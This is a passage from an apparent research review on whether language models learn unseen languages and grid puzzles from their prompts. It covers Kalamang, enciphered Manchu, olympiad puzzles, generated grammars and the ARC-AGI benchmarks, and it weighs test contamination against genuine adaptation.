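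They then tried two tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In the first, Gemini had to tell an original Kalamang sentence from a copy with two neighbouring words swapped, two random words swapped or all the words shuffled. Gemini did best with the examples and the feature summary, by up to 3 percentage points over the examples alone and 8 over the whole book. But the test used 100 sentences, so 3 points is three sentences. Also, swapping words doesn't always make a sentence ungrammatical, and none of the researchers speaks Kalamang.

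In the second task, Gemini had to gloss each part of a sentence. It glossed 46.1% correctly with the examples and feature summary, 45.4% with the examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. The best of the systems trained specifically for glossing scored 45.2%. The test contained only 447 words, so adding the summary to the examples produced only a few more correct glosses. Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical knowledge when its form and the task are suitable, but these differences are too small to support that firmly.

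### How far the negative result goes

Aycock and colleagues acknowledge that they ran most of their translation experiments on one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, because few others could fit the whole book in their context window at the time. That model dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to current ones. They also note that their test set of 100 sentences is far smaller than usual for translation.

They cite a finding that a gap of about 3 chrF points is needed before more than 90% of people agree that one system is better. The whole book's 3.6-point advantage is around that size, although chrF and chrF++ points are not quite the same. I would therefore not treat the advantage as negligible, but it needs a larger test.

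The score can also penalise something the model learned from the explanations. For a sentence meaning "He has a kidney-disease", Gemini wrote "He is sick" when given the examples and "He/She is not sick" when given the whole book. The negation is wrong, but "He/She" is correct because the Kalamang pronoun does not show gender. It loses points too, because the reference says "He".

Petty and colleagues avoid the scoring problem by testing models on generated formal grammars, where only one answer is correct. They find that models can use a grammar supplied in the prompt and that word-overlap scores strongly overstate accuracy.

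### Training models to use the material

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to make better use of such prompts. This method adjusts a model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely, and the reward here was chrF. They trained the models on four varieties of Romansh and seven other languages with published grammars, but not on Kalamang, and then tested them on the original benchmark sentences.

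Before this training, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, scored 14.7 on translation into Kalamang without material in its prompt and 25.6 with it. After training, it scored 16.9 without material and 34.6 with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the prompt better, and little from guessing Kalamang better without help.

To compare the types of material, Šnajdr and colleagues trained separate versions of the model, each with one type removed from both the training and test prompts. The table shows the versions' chrF scores on Kalamang.

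| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| No sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Removing the grammar made little difference, which agrees with Aycock and colleagues' result. But each prompt contained only two grammar excerpts, chosen for their textual overlap with the sentence. This method could easily miss the relevant rule, because the explanation of object marking may not share any words with a sentence about a dog and a fish. Training on chrF also rewards the model more for getting words right than for getting the relations between them right.

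### Step-by-step grammatical analysis

Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, asked whether models would use grammar better if the prompt showed where each rule applies. They worked with Xibe, a language of northwest China with about 30,000 speakers, and Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000. They chose these languages because both have treebanks, collections of sentences that linguists have labeled with each word's grammatical role and the word it depends on.

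Their program turned each test sentence's annotations into a partly completed analysis:

1. List the dictionary entries for all the words.
2. Start with the smallest phrases and describe each word's form and grammatical features.
3. Insert a grammar rule wherever the annotations match its conditions, from a bank of 77 rules for Xibe and 82 for Chintang.
4. State how the words in the phrase are related and leave a blank for the phrase's meaning.
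5. Combine the phrases into larger ones until the whole sentence is covered.

The model filled in the blanks and then translated the sentence into English. For comparison, another prompt gave the same dictionary entries and rules as a plain list.

The step-by-step analyses helped most models. On Chintang, the largest gain in chrF was 11.9 points, for a small Gemma 4 model. Another language model scored how well the translations preserved the meaning, from 0 to 100, and the largest gain on that score was 23.4 points, for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The gains on Xibe were smaller, and results for the smallest model were mixed.

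This is better evidence than the Kalamang experiments that models can use grammatical information, because the improvement also appears in a score for meaning. But the analyses come from human annotations of the test sentence itself, so the model doesn't have to work out which words belong together and how. Pei and colleagues describe the two prompts as containing the same linguistic information, but a plain list of rules doesn't show which words each rule connects. Part of the gain may therefore come from this extra information rather than from laying out the rules step by step.

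Pei and colleagues also tried training models to produce the analyses themselves, using both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on completed analyses. The gains were smaller and less consistent because the models learned the format but often filled it with errors. They could apply grammar when someone had analysed the sentence correctly, but they struggled to produce that analysis from the sentence and the rules.

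### Later scores and possible contamination

Several companies have since used the Kalamang benchmark to test long prompts. The first six rows below come from a table that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, published for its model and its competitors. The last two come from Meta's *Llama 4* page, which doesn't name the metric, though it is presumably chrF. All figures are for translation into Kalamang.

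| Model | No material | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 42.2 | 39.7 |

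None of these models beat the 58.3 that Google reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. The second half of the book raised the scores of Claude and both Gemini models but lowered those of Qwen-Long and both Llama models. The newest models in the table are the two Llama 4 models, released on 5 April 2025 according to Willison (2025), so the table can't show how well the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

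The claim that Kalamang was absent from training rests mainly on how little Kalamang text exists, not on a search of the training data. The grammar is freely available online. Aycock and colleagues note that the test sentences have been on a public dictionary website and in its GitHub repository since November 2020, before any of these models were trained. They argue that this matters little because the models score so low when given no Kalamang material.

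Low scores rule out easy recall, but the book could still help a model recall sentences that it can't reproduce without a cue. Golchin and colleagues' demonstrations had this effect on GPT-4, and the book's Kalamang examples could similarly cue recall of the dictionary's sentences.

The differences in score between models given no Kalamang material don't show whether a model saw the language in pretraining either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 20.2 may reflect some exposure to Kalamang, or just better guesses based on names and Indonesian words. A more direct test would give a model the book and the first half of each Kalamang test sentence, then compare its completions with those it produces for new sentences of the same kind.

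Researchers who use the benchmark still try to limit leaks. *SIEVE* (2026), a paper on training models from written material, leaves out sample questions for this reason, but copies are already online. New sentences collected from speakers and kept offline would provide a cleaner test, but only about 130 people speak Kalamang.

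## Invented and enciphered languages

Since the Kalamang material is already online, experimenters who want a language absent from pretraining data can disguise a real one by changing its spelling, or invent a new one. Either way, the prompt must supply the language through stated rules, examples or both. *Rule application* means following rules stated in the prompt, and *rule induction* means working them out from examples.

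### Manchu in a letter cipher

Manchu, an official language of China's Qing dynasty, is now critically endangered but well documented. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much each kind of material helps a model translate Manchu into English. They gave GPT-4o 337 test sentences and added one kind of material at a time. They scored the translations with chrF and a measure of similarity in meaning, which compares another model's representations of the translation and the reference.

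| Material in the prompt | chrF | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| Dictionary entries for the words | 31.8 | 58.9 |
| The above and the meanings of suffixes | 32.9 | 59.8 |
| The above and set phrases | 32.7 | 61.1 |
| The above and ten similar translated sentences | 33.7 | 61.4 |
| The above and grammar excerpts with examples | 33.8 | 60.4 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the dictionary, and Pei and colleagues conclude that grammars hardly help. But their dictionary also explained the suffixes, for example that *-i* marks possession and *-ha* a completed action, so the prompt already contained a good deal of Manchu grammar before they added the grammar excerpts.

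To test how much the models already knew of Manchu, the researchers enciphered it. They replaced each vowel with the next one in the list a, e, i, o, u, and each consonant with the next consonant, so *morin*, "horse", became *nusop*. They enciphered the Manchu in the dictionary and example sentences in the same way and left the English unchanged. The prompt still contained everything needed to look up each word, but the models could no longer recognise the words directly.

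When the prompt listed words but not suffixes, the model correctly translated *morisa* in one sentence as "horses", but it translated the enciphered form, *nusote*, as "horse". Apparently, the model had learned in training that *-sa* marks a plural and could not apply this to the enciphered suffix.

The main comparison gave six models a prompt with the dictionary, suffixes, set phrases and similar sentences. Pei and colleagues plot the results without giving exact scores, but they describe the enciphered scores as slightly lower for all the models. The drop was most noticeable for DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest score on ordinary Manchu (37.9 chrF). They suspect that DeepSeek's large Chinese training corpora contained more Manchu. They conclude that the models rely mainly on the prompt. In this test, that meant applying the word and suffix meanings it stated, with some help from examples.

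The small drop supports that conclusion, but the cipher is weak. A model that knows *morin* can work out the shift from the dictionary entry "nusop: horse" and read the rest as ordinary Manchu. Names could have the opposite effect and make the drop larger. Most of the test sentences come from a soldier's diary, which probably mentions many people and places. A model can get an unfamiliar name right by copying it from the ordinary text, but copying the enciphered name gives a wrong answer, whatever the model knows about Manchu.

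### Olympiad puzzles in a new spelling

Linguistics olympiads, contests for school students, are a ready source of rule-induction problems. A typical puzzle gives some translated words or sentences from an obscure language and asks for more translations. According to *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), the puzzles follow a principle of self-sufficiency, meaning that a contestant must be able to solve them without knowing the language or any advanced linguistics. *Linguini* (2024) uses problems from the international olympiad because, in most cases, a model will know nothing about the language beyond what the prompt contains.

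The LingOly benchmark uses the UK olympiad instead. It contains 1,133 problems from 90 puzzles, according to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025). Some puzzles concern fairly common languages, which a model could translate from memory. *Think Fast* (2026) describes a later version, LingOly-TOO, which addresses this with spelling changes that experts designed for each puzzle. One puzzle can also yield many variants.

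The miniature puzzle below is not from the benchmark, but it illustrates the method with Turkish.

| English | Turkish | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| house | ev | od |
| houses | evler | odzok |
| horse | at | ig |
| horses | atlar | igzik |
| hand | el | oz |
| hands | ? | ? |

Someone who knows Turkish can fill in *eller* without looking at the other rows. In the rewritten version, the solver has to notice that the vowel of the plural ending matches the vowel of the noun, which gives *ozzok*. The pattern is still there because each letter has the same replacement throughout. Real puzzles often depend on how letters sound. For example, a *t* may become a *d* between vowels, and a random replacement would destroy that relationship, which is probably why the benchmark needed experts.

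Rewriting a puzzle prevents a model from reproducing a memorised answer or translating from prior knowledge of the language, but the model may still recognise a familiar kind of pattern, such as matching vowels. If the English side is unchanged, a model trained on the original puzzle and its solution might identify the puzzle from its English words and recall how to solve it.

### Lost recall or awkward tokenisation

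If a model scores lower after the spelling changes, it may have been relying on recall, but the new spelling could also be harder to process. A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, usually keeps common words whole and cuts unfamiliar strings into several pieces. The model then has to handle more pieces, in combinations it has rarely seen.

Petty and colleagues found that script alone can make a large difference when GPT-5 translates between generated languages. The model did best when the target language used Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew. With Hebrew vowel marks, it got no sentences exactly right. The vocabulary was new in every script, so recall of known words can't explain the differences. The zero score may partly reflect the scoring method, because Unicode can encode the same letter and its marks in more than one order, and an exact comparison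 would count these as different.

A useful control would be to apply the same rewriting to a newly invented language, which can't be in any model's training data. Suppose, hypothetically, that rewriting lowers a model's score from 80% to 50% on Turkish puzzles and from 50% to 40% on puzzles in the invented language. The second drop can't be due to lost recall, so about 10 of the 30 points lost on Turkish would be due to the spelling. This assumes that the new spelling itself makes both sets of puzzles equally harder, so the invented words should be about as easy to tokenise as the Turkish ones before rewriting. Another check would be to respell the same puzzle in several ways that produce different numbers of tokens, and see whether the score falls as the number rises.

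### French and Latin under a stronger cipher

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, disguised French and Latin more thoroughly. Their cipher replaced some letters with a single letter and others with a pair, and each test item had its own key. They also reversed the letters in half of the French items, which turned suffixes into prefixes, and rewrote the grammar to match.

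The experiment tested GPT-4o-mini on 14 kinds of phrase or sentence, with 100 items each. Every prompt included dictionary entries for the words. Some prompts added a grammar excerpt, and others added only the excerpt's translated examples. This kept the dictionary constant, which the Kalamang experiments did not do when comparing explanations with examples. An answer generally had to match the reference exactly, but misplaced French adjectives earned half credit and word order didn't count for Latin. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the model could write out its reasoning.

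| Test | Into the disguised language: dictionary | With examples | With grammar excerpt | Into English: dictionary | With examples | With grammar excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 0 | 15 | 66 | 1 | 68 | 100 |
| Plurals with masculine adjectives | 0 | 2.5 | 31 | 3 | 59 | 96 |
| Plurals with feminine adjectives | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 72 | 94 |
| Verb forms | 0 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 23 | 33 |
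| Average of all 14 tests | 0 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 22.8 | 32.4 |

The prompts with examples test rule induction, and those with grammar excerpts mainly test rule application. The excerpts contain the same examples, so their advantage must come from the explanations. This is better evidence than the Kalamang results that a model can use grammatical explanations, at least for simple rules. But accuracy falls from 31% to 3% for feminine plural adjectives, where the model has to apply one rule after another because the dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine singular.

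The examples didn't always illustrate the rule an item needed, so some items may have been impossible to solve from the examples alone. The table therefore doesn't show that induction is harder than application.

When the prompt included grammar excerpts, fine-tuning on worked solutions for the disguised French raised average accuracy on translation into the disguised languages from 9.5% to 62.9%. Accuracy on Latin stayed between 0 and 3%. The fine-tuned model may have learned the rules of French from this training and needed the prompt only for the enciphered forms of the endings, which would explain why the improvement didn't carry over to Latin.

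The scores of zero with only a dictionary suggest that GPT-4o-mini did not break the cipher, since a model that recognised French could have produced at least some of the plurals. Marmonier and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which all failed to decipher the text. Later models might succeed, because the dictionary pairs enciphered French words with their English meanings, which gives a capable model good clues. The dictionary-only test therefore needs repeating with each new model.

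### Constructed languages that models already know

An invented language may already be familiar to a model. For *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected English translations for 21 existing constructed languages, mostly from public websites and datasets. They found about 21 million sentence pairs for Esperanto, 40,000 for Klingon and 29,000 for Quenya, one of Tolkien's Elvish languages.

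Some constructed languages also take their vocabulary from natural ones. A reader who knows English and a little Spanish can nearly understand the Interlingua sentence "Tote le esseres human nasce libere e equal in dignitate e in derectos". Ten open models translating into English without reference material averaged 35.2 chrF++ on languages with borrowed vocabulary and 14.5 on those with invented vocabulary. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 5.1 points on the first group and 9.8 on the second. The smaller gain on the first group would be expected if the model had already learned many of the borrowed words.

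Jeong and colleagues also searched the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, for sequences of eight tokens from each language. Among languages with borrowed vocabulary, those more common in the corpus had higher translation scores, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 for the two directions of translation. They found no such pattern among the five languages with invented vocabulary, but five is too few to show that exposure doesn't matter.

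A low translation score doesn't show that a model has never seen a language, because the model may know some of the words or rules without being able to translate whole sentences. A small vocabulary doesn't show this either. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, yet GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 52.1 when translating into it with no material about the language in the prompt.

### Translating with a generated grammar

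Petty and colleagues avoided these problems by generating new languages for each test. They used *synchronous context-free grammars*, sets of rules that build a sentence in two languages at once. Each rule replaces a symbol with two expansions, one per language. Here is a grammar with three rules:

1. $S \to \langle N\,V,\; V\,N \rangle$
2. $N \to \langle \text{dogs},\; \text{pilu} \rangle$
3. $V \to \langle \text{sleep},\; \text{toma} \rangle$

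The translation of "dogs sleep" starts with $S$ in both languages. Rule 1 gives $N\,V$ in the first language and $V\,N$ in the second. Rule 2 turns these into "dogs $V$" and "$V$ pilu", and rule 3 completes them as "dogs sleep" and "toma pilu". "Context-free" means a rule applies to its symbol regardless of the symbols around it.

In the actual tests, the words of both languages were random strings, which the model could not have learned in training. For example, one prompt asks for a translation of "sirlob rofxew livhuj", and the correct answer under the prompt's grammar is "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj". The prompts contained no translated sentences, so the tests measure only how well the model applies the rules. In most of the formal-language tests described earlier, the model only had to judge whether a string obeyed a rule, whereas here it has to write the whole answer.

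The table shows how accuracy (in per cent) changed with grammar size. The target language put the verb last, while the source language put it between the subject and object.

| Model and measure | 57 rules | 117 | 837 | 4,037 | 6,037 | 8,037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, exact match | 96.7 | 97.9 | 91.2 | 75.0 | 68.8 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5, chrF++ | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, exact match | 97.5 | 94.6 | 57.5 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
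| GPT-5-nano, exact match | 4.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano, right words in any order | 80.4 | 62.9 | 14.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

With the largest grammar, GPT-5 got about half the sentences wrong but still scored 90.9 on chrF++. With the smallest grammar, GPT-5-nano usually used the right words but almost never in the right order, and it still scored 85.6.

Nearly all the added rules are probably vocabulary, since each grammar size is 37 plus a round number. The decline may therefore have more to do with finding the right entry in a long list than with handling complicated syntax. Picking one entry out of 8,000 takes about 13 bits per word. GPT-5's errors fit this explanation. The most common were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, leaving a source word untranslated and omitting words. Less often, it put the right words in the wrong order or invented words.

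Averaged over the grammar sizes, GPT-5's accuracy also fell as sentences got longer, from 95% at about 5 words to 86% at 10, 75% at 20 and 73% at 36. An error rate of just under 1% per word would produce a similar decline, to 83% at 20 words and 71% at 36. Longer sentences may therefore just give the model more chances to make a mistake.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the trends. In a separate experiment with the same two word orders and 8,026 rules, GPT-5 scored 21%, not 49%. Another experiment added verb endings for person and number. With 25 rules, GPT-5 scored over 99% when neither language had these endings. When the source language had them, it scored only 40% with 25 rules and still scored 36% with 10,000. If the endings made the rules harder to apply, accuracy should have fallen much further as the grammar grew, so part of this gap may come from how the experiment generated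 or scored the sentences.

### Stating the rule as a control

Changing the grammar while keeping English words avoids the tokenisation problem. In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2025) had models rearrange and mark up English sentences according to stated rules. For example, putting the verb first turns "the cat caught the fish" into "caught the cat the fish". They tested nine sets of grammatical features and found that models handled patterns common in the world's languages more easily than rare ones.

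This suggests that familiarity with a type of grammar helps even when the prompt states every rule. Petty and colleagues found no such effect of word order for GPT-5, which did about as well with the very rare object-verb-subject order as with more common ones. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests differ in more than word order. Taguchi and Sproat's rules also covered case, tense and agreement.

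A model can fail a rule-induction test because it didn't find the rule, or because it found the rule and couldn't apply it. An experimenter can tell these apart by repeating the puzzle with the rule stated. In the rewritten Turkish puzzle, the prompt could add that the plural ending is *-zok* after *o* and *-zik* after *i*. If the model now writes *ozzok*, it can apply the rule, and its difficulty was in finding it. If it still fails, the original score is weak evidence about its ability to find rules.

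## Grid puzzles with private test sets: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Puzzles made of coloured grids contain no words, so there is no language to disguise. Chollet published the first large set in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Unlike most of the benchmarks described so far, it keeps some of its test puzzles unpublished.

### A small puzzle

Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids. An unstated rule turns the input grid of each pair into the output grid, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours, which language models usually receive as digits. The invented puzzle below is smaller than most real ones. In it, 0 is black, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

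| Pair 1, input | Pair 1, output | Pair 2, input | Pair 2, output | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 3 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 6 | 0 0 6 | 0 0 0 |
| 6 0 0 | 6 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 | 0 0 6 |

In both pairs, the green cell falls to the bottom of its column and the magenta cell stays where it is. In the new grid, the green cell on the left falls to the bottom and the one on the right stops just above the magenta cell, so the rows of the answer are 0 0 0, 0 0 3 and 3 0 6.

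Neither pair shows a green cell above a magenta one. The rule "move green cells to the bottom row" fits both pairs just as well, but it would make the green cell on the right replace the magenta one. Most people would choose the first rule because they expect solid objects to block each other. Chollet calls this kind of basic understanding Core Knowledge. Children acquire it very early, and it also includes counting, simple geometry and the idea that some things pursue goals.

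A solver gets two attempts at each new input, and an attempt is correct only if every cell is right. Random guessing is very unlikely to succeed, since even a 3-by-3 grid with three possible colours has $3^9 = 19{,}683$ possible outputs.

### Unique tasks and hidden test sets

Chollet designed the puzzles so that developers could not get a high score just by adding training data. Each puzzle has its own rule, which is meant to make it impossible to prepare for in advance, and provides only a few example pairs, too few for ordinary statistical training. Some of the puzzles are also kept private so that models can't have memorised them.

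Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe how the original puzzles were divided. The public could see 400 training puzzles and 400 evaluation puzzles, and another 100 were kept private to score competition entries. In 2024 the organisers added 100 semi-private puzzles for testing commercial models. Because the developers of these models don't hand over the weights, the organisers have to send the puzzles through each company's interface, and the company could in principle keep a copy. It wouldn't receive the answers, but it could have people solve the puzzles.

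Even the fully private set leaked some information, because the organisers used the same 100 puzzles in four competitions and disclosed an estimated 10,000 scores. One score reveals almost nothing, but a team that changes part of its program and sees its score rise has learned something about the hidden puzzles.

Some solvers also did well without learning much from the pairs. In the 2020 competition, the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles and all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by trying huge numbers of programs until one fitted the pairs. This is a form of component reuse, in which a search combined components supplied by human programmers.

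ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but makes such searches harder. Its puzzles tend to have larger grids and several interacting rules, or steps that depend on the previous step's result. Reviewers also removed overlaps, which they defined as pairs of puzzles that a single program would probably solve. The semi-private and private sets each contain 120 puzzles. At least two people from the general public solved each puzzle, and 75% of human attempts succeeded.

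### From 3% to 96%

For years, language models solved almost no ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on the public training puzzles.

The released version of o3 scored much lower, and Chollet and colleagues report that it solved almost none of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, where they treat scores below 5% as noise. Scores have risen quickly since then, as the table shows (in per cent).

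| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0 | 68.8 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96 | 84.6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 92.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 95.0 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives the February figures. ARC Prize verified the GPT-5.6 Sol score, but OpenAI reported the GPT-6 Astra score itself. The newest row is from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which also lists 94.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2.

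Five models on that page score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, perhaps because the remaining puzzles contain mistakes or have more than one reasonable answer. Scores on either version no longer separate the strongest models, and how those models came to solve the puzzles is a more interesting question.

### The colour code

When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt showed each grid as an array of digits, with no mention of ARC-AGI or of the digits standing for colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". Both pairings match the benchmark's colour code.

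The match is unlikely to be luck. A model that assigned the benchmark's ten colours to the ten digits at random would get both of these right once in 90 tries, and that assumes the model treats the digits as colours in the first place. The standard colour numbers for computer terminals don't explain the match either, because there green is 2 and magenta is 5. ARC Prize concludes that Gemini's training data contained a lot of ARC material, which seems right.

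But this evidence shows only that Gemini had learned the format. Hundreds of public puzzles use the same code, as do many programs and articles about them, so a model could learn it without seeing any hidden puzzles. The quoted reasoning names two colours and describes a pattern, but contains no sign that the model recalled the answer.

A zero-shot baseline, in which the prompt contains only the new input and no demonstration pairs, would test for stored solutions more directly. A solver that had never seen the puzzle would have no way to know the rule, so getting the output exactly right on many puzzles would be strong evidence of item recall.

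### Covering a private set without seeing it

A developer can prepare a model for hidden puzzles without having any of them. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how:

1. A model generates new puzzles of the same kind.
2. A model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning and repeats the process.

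According to the paper, this can scale to millions of puzzles. They would cover the possible rules so densely that a model would need little or no adaptation for a hidden puzzle.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every puzzle applies two operations in order, such as "let green cells fall" and then "mirror the grid", each chosen from a set of 200. That makes 200 × 200 = 40,000 rules. A million randomly generated puzzles would cover each rule about 25 times on average, and would almost certainly cover every rule in the hidden set. A model trained on them would then only have to use the pairs in a hidden puzzle to identify one of 40,000 known rules, which takes about 15 bits of information. By the definitions used here, this would be task recognition, even though neither the puzzle nor its answer had leaked.

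Longer combinations make this much harder. With three operations there are 8 million rules, and a million random puzzles would cover only about 12% of them. ARC-AGI-2's emphasis on combining rules should therefore offer some protection. But a model may not need to have practised the exact combination if it has practised all the parts and many similar combinations. The regression experiments had a similar limit, because a model that stored enough tasks gave nearly the same answers as one that had learned a general method.

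The design of ARC-AGI-2 may have made this kind of preparation easier. Its creators wanted scores on the public evaluation set to predict scores on the hidden sets, so they matched the sets until average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. Sets can be equally difficult without using the same kinds of rules, but the more the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, the more useful the public ones are as models for generating practice material. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends making future private sets unlike any public examples, and its own puzzles are interactive.

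There is public evidence that generated puzzles help. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, relied heavily on them and scored 24% on the private set. Its model had only 4 billion weights and had to run within the competition's computing limits. The team also used test-time training, which updates the weights on the pairs of each new puzzle, so its score doesn't measure in-context learning.

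It is much less certain whether the companies behind the leading models did the same. ARC Prize believes that their models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in this way, but it can't tell whether the companies intended it or how much it raised the scores. The only evidence it presents from a model's own output is the colour code, which training on the public puzzles alone would also explain.

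### Signs of adaptation

ARC Prize attributes the scores only partly to overfitting. It says reasoning models also have some "fluid intelligence", its term for the ability to solve new problems, and can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from what they know. But it says they still need to know the general domain, a limit it doesn't think applies to people.

Its comparison with ordinary language models gives this view some support. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that don't reason at test time still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although the public puzzles had been online for more than six years. Having seen such puzzles is therefore not enough to do well on them. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because developers train reasoning models further and might use generated puzzles at that stage.

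A test that leaves the weights unchanged avoids this problem. The company Poetiq built a program that has Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions and improve them using feedback. This raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The 23-point gain can't come from more training, so the model must have worked out something more from the puzzles, although repeated attempts also gave it more chances to come across a rule it already knew.

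The length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to how new a puzzle was to it. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. ARC Prize notes that models in their higher reasoning modes write more even when a puzzle doesn't require it.

Models released at around the same time can also score very differently. In October 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3%. Every developer has access to the public puzzles, so access alone doesn't explain a high score. The gap could reflect better reasoning, more practice on generated puzzles or both. Vahdati and colleagues conclude that rising scores aren't enough to distinguish real gains in reasoning from contamination and tuning to the benchmark. To settle this, developers would have to disclose what they trained on, or testers would have to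 use rules that generated puzzles are unlikely to cover.

### A solver with no pretraining

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tested how far a solver could get with no training data beyond the puzzle itself. For each puzzle, their system, CompressARC, starts a 76,000-weight network with random weights and trains it for about 20 minutes on only that puzzle, with the answer removed.

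CompressARC looks for a short description of the whole puzzle. The network turns a set of random numbers, $z$, into a full set of grids, including the missing output. Training adjusts the network's weights and the distribution of $z$, which has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, to reduce

$$L = \text{KL}\big(N(\mu, \Sigma)\,\|\,N(0, I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy on the known grids}.$$

The first term measures how much information $z$ carries about the puzzle, by comparing the distribution of $z$ with pure noise. The second measures how much information is needed to correct the network's mistakes on the puzzle's known grids. The missing output doesn't appear in the second term, so the network fills it in using the shortest description it has found.

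One of Liao and Gu's examples shows why a short description tends to give the right answer. Light blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour the boxes according to their position. The top box is always red, the bottom one blue, the right one green and the left one yellow. Storing one of ten colours takes about 3.3 bits, so storing these four colours separately for two solved grids would take about 27 bits. A single table that links each direction to a colour takes about 13 bits, and it also gives the colours for the unsolved grid.

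The network reached this solution in stages. After 50 training steps it had copied the light blue lines into the answer, and after 200 it filled the spaces between them with patches of colour. By step 350 the colours matched the directions. Liao and Gu examined $z$ after training and found that it encoded the positions of the lines and a table of colours and directions.

CompressARC solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of its training puzzles. It can't have recalled any of them, because its weights were random at the start of each puzzle. At least a fifth of the evaluation puzzles can therefore be solved without recall. Liao and Gu report that a brute-force search solved 40% of the private puzzles without any training data, so those puzzles don't require recall either. A language model's score in this range would be weak evidence of whether it relied on recall.

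The comparison has limits, because Liao and Gu built a lot of knowledge into the network's design. The network treats rotated, mirrored and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and has operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They also used the training puzzles to improve this design. A standard image network trained on the pairs of each puzzle in the same way solved only 0.75%, so the design matters a lot. CompressARC also learns by changing its weights, so its results show what information the pairs contain, but not that a language model can learn that information in context. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved about 4%, below the level that Chollet and colleagues consider meaningful.

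### Random tokens in place of digits

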